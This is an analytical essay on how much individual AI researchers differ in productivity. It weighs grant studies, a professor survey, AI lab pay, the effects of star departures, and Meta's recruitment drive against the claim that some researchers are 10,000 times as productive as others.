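We can't learn from simulations how much one lucky event adds to a real career. The question matters because early success brings resources and attention that produce more success. This process is called cumulative advantage, and the sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect in 1968. The effect is hard to measure because able people also tend to succeed early.

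Grant competitions can help separate ability from luck and resources. Applicants just above the cut-off for funding are much like those just below it, so which of them get the grant has little to do with ability. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared these two groups in the Netherlands in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), and found that people who narrowly won an early grant later won more funding than those who narrowly missed it.

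More funding does not necessarily lead to more or better research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Beforehand, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all 11 characteristics checked, including past papers and citations.

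Over the next ten years, the near-miss applicants and winners who stayed in the NIH system published about the same number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. But a near miss raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by 12.6 percentage points. If the people who left produced nothing, their absence would roughly cancel out the better results of those who stayed.

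Wang and colleagues think that being rejected for an NIH grant itself made scientists better, but the result may also reflect who stayed. They counted scientists as active only if they applied for or received another NIH grant. Rejected scientists may be more likely to apply again once they have a successful paper, which would make the remaining group look better even if rejection taught nobody anything. To correct for people leaving, Wang and colleagues removed some of the least successful grant winners, and the rejected scientists still did better. That correction may not be enough if having a successful paper affects who applies again.

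In the first five years, the winners received about $0.29 million more per person from the NIH than the near-miss group, and after that the difference disappeared. This modest, temporary advantage didn't lead to more papers or better-cited ones among those who stayed, which matters more for judging how widely ability varies. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), a British study of medical researchers, found a similar pattern. Winning an early grant raised later research income but made no other difference to academic output in the sample as a whole, although women who won gained in citations and influence.

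Cumulative advantage therefore seems to work largely by affecting who gets money and who stays in research. That can greatly inflate the spread in career totals, because someone who leaves after five years stops publishing. But these comparisons cover only people near the cut-off, so they can't show what decades of large grants do for the head of a laboratory with 50 staff.

### What professors would pay for more money and time

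*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates researchers' productivity without counting papers. It uses a survey that asked US professors how much salary they would give up for more research money or more free time. The more a researcher can do with an extra $100,000, the more salary they should be willing to give up for it.

In the simplest case, output is *Y* = *αX*, where *X* is the amount of some input and *α* is the researcher's productivity. If everyone values a unit of output at *p* dollars, an extra unit of input is worth *pα* dollars to the researcher. A researcher who would pay three times as much as a colleague for that unit then believes they are three times as productive.

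The survey went to 131,672 professors at about 150 large research institutions, and Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers of 4,003. Only 3.3% responded, but their publication and grant records were similar to those of the other professors. Respondents considered four hypothetical five-year offers: $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, $1 million more, no administrative duties, or 20 more hours of these duties a month. For each offer, they gave the lowest salary they would accept. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. At that rate, the $250,000 would be worth a pay cut of $5,000 a year over the five years.

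To get from these answers to productivity, Bertolotti and colleagues needed a model with two inputs:

*Y* = *α* × *B*^*γ* × *R*^(1−*γ*)

Here *B* is the researcher's funding, *R* is the time spent on research, and *γ* is the importance of funding relative to time. They infer *γ* from how professors divide their time between research and raising money. A professor with roughly average figures has $147,000 a year in funding, does 960 hours of research and raises $400 per hour of fundraising, so *γ* is 147,000 / (147,000 + 400 × 960), or 0.28.

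The salary answers show how much professors generally value pay, research output and free time. Given these values, each professor's *α* follows from their working hours and funding. Someone who gives up free time to work long hours on research must expect to achieve a lot in those hours.

Within five broad fields, such as natural sciences or medicine, the 90–10 ratio of *α* was about 52. It fell to about 29 after Bertolotti and colleagues controlled for narrower field, rank, background and type of research. If *α* follows a lognormal curve, the best researcher in 1,000 has 117 times the median *α* at a ratio of 52, and 58 times at a ratio of 29.

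The table compares these estimates with those from the *Q* model. Because *Q* measures citations per paper rather than total output, the second row multiplies it by the number of papers in a career, using the variances and small correlation that Sinatra and colleagues reported.

| Estimate | 90–10 ratio | Best in 1,000, as a multiple of the median | Best in a million, as a multiple of the median |
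|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* of long-serving physicists | 3.2 | 4 | 9 |
| *Q* times number of papers, same physicists | 8.8 | 14 | 56 |
| *α* of US professors, after controls | 29 | 58 | 520 |
| *α* of US professors, within broad fields | 52 | 117 | 1,500 |

The figures for professors imply that 10x researchers are quite common. With a 90–10 ratio of 29, about one professor in 25 would be at least ten times as productive as the median, but fewer than one in 800 billion would be at least 10,000 times as productive. With a ratio of 52, about one in 900 million would reach 10,000 times the median.

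The last column may be too low, because Bertolotti and colleagues found that the top end of the distribution follows a power law with an exponent of 2 to 3. With an exponent of 2, the share of researchers above a given level falls to a quarter whenever the level doubles. Extending such a curve from the best researcher in 1,000 puts the best in a million at between 580 and 3,700 times the median. Under the assumptions that give 3,700, about one researcher in 7 million would reach 10,000 times the median. This supports the claim better than any count of papers does, but it still implies that the few hundred thousand people who, by Altman's estimate, could do this kind of AI research probably include no one at that level.

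### How much of the 29 is ability

Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that variation in *α* accounts for 46% of the variance in log output between researchers. The rest comes from differences in funding, time and the relative importance of the two. They regard their ratios as plausible upper bounds.

The offers were hypothetical, so nobody actually took a pay cut. The answers also reflect what professors believe about their productivity, not what they achieve. Beliefs about the future have the advantage of leaving out luck in which projects succeed, but professors' errors in judging themselves can widen the measured spread. If they typically over- or underestimate themselves by a factor of two, and these errors are unrelated to their true productivity, a measured ratio of 29 corresponds to a true ratio of about 17. The best in 1,000 would then be 31 times the median instead of 58. The measured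 spread could also be too narrow, if exceptional people modestly assume that they are closer to average.

A love of research can also be mistaken for productivity. Someone who works 60 hours a week because they enjoy it will seem to expect great results. Bertolotti and colleagues allow for differences in taste only through a single index of each professor's characteristics, so some of these differences probably end up in *α*.

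Another difficulty is that comparisons of *α* depend on the units, because *γ* varies between professors. Suppose two professors have *γ* values of 0.2 and 0.6, and the same *α* when funding is in dollars. If funding is in thousands of dollars instead, the second professor's *α* is 16 times the first's. Comparing what each professor would produce with a typical budget and typical hours would avoid this problem, and could give a wider or narrower spread.

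Most importantly for the 10,000x claim, Bertolotti and colleagues can't separate fixed ability from accumulated advantage. A professor with well-trained assistants, good equipment and helpful contacts gets more out of an extra dollar than an equally able newcomer, and that difference counts towards *α*.

Some checks support the estimates of *α*. Professors with a higher *α* have more publications and citations, and the 90–10 ratio of citations in the sample, adjusted for field, is 56, close to the ratio of 52 for *α*. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because citations also reflect luck and reputation and should therefore vary more than productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues also cite the 1968 experiment on programmers as showing similarly large differences, but its 28-to-1 ratio shrinks a great deal in fairer comparisons.

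Their model also measures the Matthew effect. Professors whose past grants, publications or citations were one standard deviation higher had roughly 5% to 10% more resources than their productivity justified. This fits the evidence from grant competitions that past success distorts funding but doesn't explain most of the differences between researchers.

### From professors to employees of AI companies

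The method depends on professors raising their own money, deciding how to spend it and choosing how many hours to work. Employees of AI companies do little of this. Managers decide how much experiment compute each person gets from a shared cluster, so chips that one person uses are unavailable to others. A survey could still ask employees how much pay they would give up for a larger share of the compute. Their answers would show what the chips are worth to them, but the company would gain less than that, because colleagues would lose the same chips.

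Researchers at the same company share a cluster, a code base and technical staff, which should also remove some of the differences that *α* picks up among professors at different universities. A professor who moves to a company leaves the old laboratory behind. But cumulative advantage can also occur inside a company if researchers who succeed early get more compute for their next idea.

Selection makes a larger difference, and its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose productivity varies as much among all potential AI researchers as among the professors, with a 90–10 ratio of 29, and a company hires only from the top 1%. The 90–10 ratio among its employees would be 2.6. The best employee in 1,000 would be about 9 times as productive as the company's median researcher, compared with 58 times in the whole population. With a power law at the top, the company's figure would be between 8 and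 22 times.

No company can select so precisely. If it hires the top 1% based on interviews and past work, and these have a correlation of 0.5 with log productivity, the 90–10 ratio among its employees would be about 19, and the best in 1,000 would be roughly 36 times as productive as the median. The better a company is at recognising talent, the less its researchers should differ. An executive's claim that the company hires only the best is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that a few of its researchers are each worth thousands of the others.

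## What pay does and does not show about productivity

An AI researcher who is offered a hundred times what another earns isn't necessarily a hundred times as productive. Some people treat such offers as proof that researchers differ enormously, because companies compete hard for researchers and can judge their work. But this inference is sound only if the pay figures are accurate and pay rises in proportion to productivity, and both assumptions are doubtful.

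### Who earns what

Epoch AI estimates that AI postdocs, who hold temporary university research jobs after a doctorate, earn about $50,000 a year. Superstars at the leading companies earn over $30 million, and most of their colleagues earn around $1 million. These are rough estimates, and the superstar figure comes from news reports.

Company averages are better documented. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir's (2026) *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, which draws on the company's updated prospectus. That is about $1.3 million a year. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the total, according to 杨's (2026) *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. At OpenAI, stock pay alone averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That is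 about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

These averages cover all staff, not just researchers, and a few very large packages can distort them. If 100 people at OpenAI had received $30 million each, that would have been half the total, and everyone else would have averaged about $770,000.

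Securities filings usually disclose individual pay only for top executives. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists $18 million for Anthropic's chief executive in 2025 and $16.4 million for its president, Daniela Amodei. The much larger figures for researchers' pay come from rivals and unnamed sources.

The best-known figure comes from Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering many OpenAI employees "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in annual pay (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman says Meta is offering obscene $100M bonuses*). Altman was trying to keep these employees, and he added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta disputed the figure internally. But according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*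 (宁, 2026), Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which also competes with Meta, said the offers were real and were cheap compared with the value such people create.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts it at up to $1.5 billion, but only with the highest bonuses and a strong performance by Meta's stock. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. Kabir wrote in November that Meta had recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion. If that researcher was Tulloch, the figure may well refer to the offer he refused.

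| Who | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI postdoc | about $50,000 a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Average Anthropic employee, 2026 | about $1.3 million a year | Company filing |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | $1.5 million in stock | Press report of figures shown to investors |
| Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | $18 million | Company filing |
| Superstar researcher | over $30 million a year | Epoch AI's estimate from news reports |
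| OpenAI staff whom Meta approached, 2025 | $100 million to sign, and more per year | Altman's allegation; Mann agreed that the offers were real, Meta disputed the figure |
| Andrew Tulloch, 2025 | up to $1.5 billion in total | Press report of an offer he declined |

Even if pay were proportional to productivity, these figures would imply differences far smaller than 10,000x. Someone who earns $100 million a year at a company where the median researcher earns $1 million would be a 100x researcher, while a 10,000x researcher there would earn $10 billion a year.

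The ratios are larger when stars are compared with postdocs. A $30 million salary is 600 times a postdoc's, and a $100 million salary is 2,000 times. But a postdoc who takes a million-dollar job at an AI company gets a 20-fold raise without becoming 20 times as good at research.

Pay figures also depend on the method used to value stock. According to Stanciuc, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, received $10.9 million by the usual measure, but about 20 times as much, $213.9 million, by one that includes changes in the value of stock he doesn't fully own yet.

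### How a small edge becomes a large salary

In a 1981 paper, the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why stars earn so much more than people who are nearly as good. He remarked that most consumers "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between the first rank and the second (quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*). According to Epoch AI's summary, this superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that a larger quantity of slightly worse work can't easily replace it.

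Suppose an AI product brings in $40 billion a year, and half of any extra revenue goes to chips and other costs. That revenue is realistic, since Anthropic brought in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A researcher who makes the product 1% better, and so raises revenue by 1%, adds $400 million in revenue and $200 million in profit. A slightly weaker researcher who makes it 0.9% better adds $180 million in profit.

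Suppose many researchers of the weaker kind are available for $1 million a year, and they would all find the same improvements, so there is no point in hiring two. The company should be willing to pay the better researcher up to $21 million, because the extra 0.1% is worth $20 million and nobody else can supply it. The better researcher can therefore earn 21 times as much while being only 1.11 times as good. At a company with a thousandth of the revenue, the same 0.1% would be worth only $20,000.

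Whether the researcher gets $21 million depends on competition. If no other company can use the extra 0.1%, an offer slightly above $1 million may be enough. If several large companies want it, they will bid the salary up towards $21 million.

This result depends mostly on the second condition. If two of the weaker researchers found different improvements, they would together make the product about 1.8% better for $2 million. The company would then pay the better researcher only about $1.11 million, and pay would be a good measure of productivity. The MIT lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2018) make the same distinction. Wages are proportional to skill in a conventional market for skills, but in a model by the economist Michael Sattinger, earnings also depend on where people work, so they can be far more unequal than ability but never less unequal.

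Epoch AI argues that AI companies meet both conditions. ChatGPT's almost one billion users all rely on a handful of models, so one improvement can reach everyone. And because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, hiring more researchers doesn't make up for worse judgement about which experiments to run.

Pay in other occupations fits the first condition. Epoch AI notes that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. A film can reach any number of people, but a truck driver can deliver only one load at a time.

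Economists don't all accept Rosen's account. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that superstar earnings can arise without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disagrees with Rosen more fundamentally. Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by less than their success suggests, while Adler thinks people can become stars without being more talented at all. Altman seems to suspect something similar in AI. According to Ma, he said that some companies had decided to "go after a few shiny names" when thousands of other people could do the work.

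### Three insights or two

Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments, in which a star gets three insights and a very good researcher gets two, shows how extreme the effect can be. Suppose each insight is worth $100 million and the company already employs one very good researcher. Hiring a second would add nothing, because they would find the same two insights. Hiring the star would add $100 million, the value of the third insight, even though the star is only 1.5 times as good.

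The example depends on very good researchers all finding the same two insights. If each instead learned from a random two of the ten experiments, a pair of researchers would together learn from 3.6 on average, more than the star. Hiring more researchers would then make up for lower individual quality quite easily. But if the star's advantage is in choosing which experiments to run, extra colleagues don't help, because they have to share the ten slots. Two very good researchers with five slots each would get one insight each, the same total as one of them working alone with all ten.

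How much the superstar effect explains depends on how much researchers' ideas overlap and how scarce the slots are, and Epoch AI has no measurements of either. It concludes only that a 100-fold pay gap need not reflect a 100-fold gap in quality. It also notes that stars would earn less if there were many of them, since each would add less to what the others find. The salaries are therefore hard to reconcile with Altman's belief that many thousands of people could do this work, unless companies can't identify those people.

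### What else the money buys

Epoch AI also lists reasons for high pay that have little to do with research skill. One is that the companies believe they are racing for a prize that could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even if winning were worth only $1 trillion in total, a company could justify paying $100 million to someone who raised its chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points.

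Companies in a race also benefit from keeping researchers away from competitors. One argument is that companies base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. Suppose a researcher would bring in $50 million for whichever of two companies hires them, and $30 million of that would come out of the other company's profits. Each company is then $80 million better off hiring the researcher than letting the other do so, and may bid up to $80 million for someone who brings in $50 million.

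Researchers who change companies also know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer hasn't run. That knowledge can be worth a lot, but it is weak evidence of ability, since any colleague who saw the same results could bring it too. Its value is temporary, because the new employer needs to learn each result only once.

Many of the best-paid researchers manage teams. Someone who makes 50 people 10% more productive adds as much output as five extra researchers would. That contribution depends on having a team, so the manager isn't necessarily a 5x researcher when working alone.

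Employers may be wrong about how much researcher quality matters, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Bidding makes such mistakes worse, because the company that overestimates a researcher the most tends to make the highest offer. If five companies estimate someone's value independently and are typically off by a factor of two, the highest estimate will tend to be about 2.2 times the true value and the second highest about 1.4 times. Careful companies bid less to allow for this, but a company desperate to catch up may not.

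### Why the buyers may be right

People who think pay reflects productivity can point out that these companies often know the work of the people they pay. Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before he left in 2023, so Meta could judge him on far more than an interview and a famous paper. Companies also pay to keep people whose work they see every day. In August 2025, OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to members of its research and engineering teams, in some cases worth several million dollars each, according to CTech.

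The superstar effect means that pay could be very unequal even if researchers differed little in quality, but it doesn't show that the differences are small. A star who earns $30 million at a company where the median researcher earns $1 million is paid 30 times as much. That ratio is within the productivity range of 9 to 36 that the survey of professors implied for the best researcher in 1,000 at a selective company. Pay in strict proportion to productivity could therefore produce much of the observed gap, although the professors' figures were plausible upper bounds.

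Pay can also understate how much someone contributes. Altman has no equity in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000, according to Fortune. That salary is about 1.5 times Epoch AI's figure for a postdoc. Oracle's co-chief executive Clayton Magouyrk received $627.5 million in 2025, about 35 times as much as Dario Amodei, but few people would say he contributed that much more. Researchers also turn down money because they care about the work, their colleagues or the company's aims. Employers have no reason to pay for the benefit that competitors get when a researcher's ideas spread.

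If the best researchers give up more money for such reasons than their colleagues do, the gap in productivity between them could be larger than the gap in pay. Sattinger's result that earnings are always at least as unequal as ability doesn't rule this out, because his model assumes a competitive market in which people take the job that pays most. The productivity ratio could therefore be larger than the pay ratio, or smaller because of the superstar effect.

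A company that agrees to pay a researcher $100 million presumably expects to be at least $100 million better off than it would be without them. A declined offer is evidence of the same expectation, if the offer was real. But a tiny improvement in research can be enough to justify that sum. The four largest cloud companies reportedly plan more than $700 billion of capital spending this year, mostly for data centres and AI chips. A company responsible for a quarter of that would recover $100 million if a researcher made the spending 0.06% more effective. If the company's methods normally become three times as efficient every year, they improve by 0.06% in less than five hours.

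## What changes when top researchers arrive or leave

A researcher's pay shows what a company expects them to add, but measuring what they actually add requires looking at what happens without them. If a few people produce most of the progress, their field or company should slow down sharply when they leave.

In an online forum, Terence Coelho asked how many AI researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of progress at the leading companies for a year. He assumed that someone who knew all the researchers' records would choose who left, and that the companies could hire replacements immediately.

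If a laboratory doesn't replace the top researchers who leave, the output it loses depends on how widely productivity varies. On a lognormal curve, the people more than *σ* standard deviations above the median produce half the output. The earlier estimate for a company that selects imperfectly was a 90–10 ratio of 19. In a laboratory of 1,000 with that ratio, output would halve if the top 125 people left. With a ratio of 2.6, it would take about 355 departures. If the best researcher in 1,000 were 10,000 times as productive as the median, losing the top one or two people would be enough.

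This calculation simply adds up individual researchers' output. When a star leaves, colleagues also lose the star's ideas and help, while money, equipment and unsolved problems become available to others. Economists have measured how these changes affect the people left behind by studying events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work. Their estimates exclude the star's own lost output.

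### When eminent scientists die

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, by their citations, funding, patents or honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. The study compared the number of papers published by their coauthors at US medical schools with the number published by similar coauthors of elite scientists who were still alive, giving more weight to papers in influential journals.

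After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% and did not recover. Part of the drop was the loss of joint papers, but the number of papers they wrote without the star also fell, by about 5%. As a check, the analysis was repeated on the comparison group with made-up dates of death, and it showed no effect.

The average star had 47 of these coauthors. If each loses 5% of their output, the total loss is about the output of two and a half coauthors. That is a large contribution for one person to make through other people's work, but far less than the contribution of hundreds or thousands of researchers. This estimate leaves out students and people who only read the star's papers, so the full effect could be larger.

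The losses seem to come more from missing the star's ideas than from missing the star's connections. Coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2% of their output, while those at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere. The loss was greater if the star was heavily cited, but not if the star was especially well funded or had ties to the panels that award grants. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the deaths of ordinary coauthors would have had smaller effects, but they didn't study any, so we can't use their 8% figure to work out how many median researchers a star is worth.

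It also doesn't show whether the field as a whole slowed down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined that question using the deaths of 452 stars, some after long illnesses. It identified the small fields in which each star had recently worked, using an automatic measure of similarity between papers, and compared them with similar fields whose stars had survived.

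Papers by the star's collaborators in these fields fell 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose 8.6%. After five years, the increase fully made up for the decrease. Most of the new papers came from researchers who had done little or no work in the field before. They worked on its mainstream questions but mostly didn't build on the star's work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

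So the stars had been keeping others out, at least to some extent. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars did this by controlling funding or journals. Outsiders mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests they had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

A sceptic can take this as evidence that even eminent scientists are replaceable within about five years. But the outsiders presumably gave up other work, and the study doesn't count what their old fields lost. An AI company that needed five years to recover from losing its best researcher would also have fallen far behind.

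### Dismissed professors and emigrating mathematicians

In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwanted scholars from German universities. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody because they employed no one in these groups. Fabian Waldinger used these differences in several studies, whose results at first seem to conflict.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. Losing colleagues at their own university, even excellent ones, did not reduce their output. A draft of the study (Waldinger, 2009) also found that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. That result no longer appears in the published version's abstract, so it deserves less weight.

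Doctoral students suffered much more. In mathematics, 18.3% of professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) traced the later careers of everyone who took a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. A student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, and 10 points more likely to become a full professor, when the quality of the professors, measured by citations, was one standard deviation higher. The student's work also received 6.3 more lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11.

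*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how the dismissals and wartime bombing affected whole departments. Departments that lost scientists produced less for decades, while those that lost buildings recovered. Losing stars did the most damage because stars had attracted other good scientists. This doesn't contradict the finding that the remaining colleagues individually did as well as before, since a department's total output falls when people leave.

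*Which Peers Matter?* suggests that the results are mixed because the effect depends on which peers leave. In the paper, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed. Those who stayed published about 7% more papers a year for every 10% of the mathematicians working on their topics who left. Losing department colleagues or average coauthors had no consistent effect. But the 5% of mathematicians with the best coauthors published 8% less for every 10% of their coauthors who emigrated.

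Borjas and Doran explain this as a contest between shared ideas and limited resources. In the simplest version of their model, 1% more researchers changes what each one can produce by

*φ* − *s* percent

where *φ* is the strength of the benefit from other people's ideas and *s* is the share of output that depends on resources such as jobs and computers. If *φ* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, 10% more researchers makes each of them about 3% less productive. If the resources also grow by 10%, the loss disappears and each researcher becomes about 2% more productive.

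The arrival of stars can hurt the people already there. Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians came to the United States, American mathematicians who worked on the same topics published much less. Researchers at an AI company compete for chips much as mathematicians compete for jobs and journal pages, and when a star leaves, the company's other researchers can use the chips that star was using.

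### What Meta got for its money

Meta made the best-known attempt to buy progress by hiring researchers. The first list of recruits to its superintelligence group became public at the end of June 2025. Nolan names five who had worked at OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal, who co-created OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao, who led its work on synthetic data.

Meta had been far behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. A year later the new group's first model scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put Meta in a tie for third among US companies, though the Chinese model Kimi K3 was also ahead of it. In September, Artificial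 Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) ranked a version of Meta's newest model for selected partners behind only two of Anthropic's models. The public version scored one point lower, level with OpenAI's best.

These rankings are more informative than the scores because the index changes. The April model's score had dropped from 52 to 43 by August. Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, wasn't necessarily worse than its predecessors, even though it scored only 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

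Meta therefore went from far behind to near the top within about 14 months of hiring the group. Someone who believes in star researchers would have predicted this. However, much else changed over the same period:

- **Method.** The Llama 4 models that scored so badly were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rivals had already shown how much this helped, so Meta would probably have gained a lot from it with its old staff.
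- **Compute.** In Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company calls the model the next step on its "scaling ladder", which suggests that larger training runs were part of the plan. Running a model for longer also raises its score. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per test task, about 50 times as much as Meta's small model Muse Ember, which scored eight points less.
- **Data.** Meta invested up to $15 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new group.
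- **Management.** Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes a multibillion-dollar overhaul of Meta's whole AI organisation.
- **Delay.** Meta released no new model of this kind for a year, while the whole industry improved.

Knowledge the recruits brought from their old companies could also explain a quick jump, but it would explain later gains less well. Meta was still rising in the rankings more than a year after the first recruits arrived, which is mild evidence that they contributed more than that knowledge.

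Public rankings can also make a company that is catching up look closer to the leaders than it is. When Meta's Muse Spark came out, The Decoder warned that Meta might remain behind, because Anthropic had already set a higher standard with a model called Mythos.

Other companies' results give a rough idea of where Meta would have been without the hiring, and so of what the hiring added. In September, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 60, one point less than the public version of Muse Spark 1.3. As far as is publicly known, Z.ai had made no comparable effort to hire OpenAI's researchers. A company evidently doesn't need Meta's recruits to get this close to the best models, although Z.ai could learn from models and papers that others had released.

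### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI lost these same recruits. If any of them had been doing thousands of times as much as its median researcher, its progress should have nearly stopped when they left. Instead, OpenAI's best model beat Meta's in April and August 2026 and was roughly level with it in September. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index.

In July 2025, Altman told staff that Meta had missed OpenAI's top people and "had to go quite far down their list". If so, we can't learn from these departures what the very best researchers are worth. But those who left included a co-creator of the o-series. If that person was quite far down the list, many others must rank higher, which fits better with Altman's view that many people can do this work than with the view that a handful of researchers are irreplaceable.

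Earlier departures included top people such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who left in May 2024. Four months later, the company released o1, its first reasoning model and one of its most important advances. Work on o1 had begun long before he left, so its release doesn't show that OpenAI could do without him. Departing researchers leave behind their code, their results and the colleagues they trained. The loss may take a year or more to show in a released model, and by then the company has hired many new people and bought far more chips.

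Anthropic is the strongest case for the importance of a few people. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six other former employees. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic took several years to catch up. But by September 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with the top two models on the index.

Anthropic's founders needed billions of dollars, many chips and thousands of employees to do this, and good management may have mattered as much as research skill. People also remember Anthropic because it succeeded, while other well-known researchers started companies that never had a leading model. An estimate of how much founders matter would have to include all these companies and account for investors giving the most money to founders they already believe in.

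### Small teams near the front

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that a small group can get close to the leading labs. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model lists about 200 contributors and puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems.

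DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that no mysterious geniuses were behind the company's previous model. He said most of the people who made it were recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university. They had no record at a leading AI company, so DeepSeek's competitors would hardly have offered them $100 million. They may have been stars whom nobody had noticed yet, or many people may be able to do such work when they have good management and enough chips.

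The investment firm that owned DeepSeek had bought thousands of AI chips before US export controls made them hard to get. DeepSeek could also read other companies' papers, and OpenAI accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models. Catching up is easier than leading because others have already run the experiments that failed. Small teams that nearly catch up with the leaders therefore show that few people are needed to follow, but they are weaker evidence about how many are needed to make the next advance.

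### Was someone else close behind?

The contribution of a discovery depends on how long the field would otherwise have waited for it. If a researcher finds an idea that makes training ten times as efficient, and someone else would have found it six months later, the field gains six months' use of the idea. That can be worth a lot of money to the company that gets it first, but it adds much less to overall progress than the tenfold gain suggests.

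Eight people at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. It would be hard to single out one of them as the 10,000x researcher. They listed themselves in random order and described their contributions as equal. According to their note on who did what, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the basic idea, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer contributed several of the central components.

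Others were working towards the same goal. Attention, which lets a model draw on the most relevant words in a text, had been public since 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that used attention and, like the transformer, could process all the words of a text at once during training. It still relied on an older technique, convolution, to combine neighbouring words. Nobody can know how long someone else would have taken to drop convolution, but a year or two seems much more likely than ten.

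"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by 2023. Noam Shazeer returned in 2024 to help lead work on its Gemini models, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three models ahead of Muse Spark. Shazeer's return may have contributed to that result, but Google achieved it without the other seven, and its enormous supply of chips would explain it about as well.

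With reasoning models, the gap was even shorter. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published reports on the same day describing similar methods. Both trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answers were correct. Neither discovery was fully independent, because o1 had already shown that such training could work, which made the search much easier. But DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1. Without OpenAI, the advance would probably have come later, but perhaps not much later.

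Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, and three had in 51.

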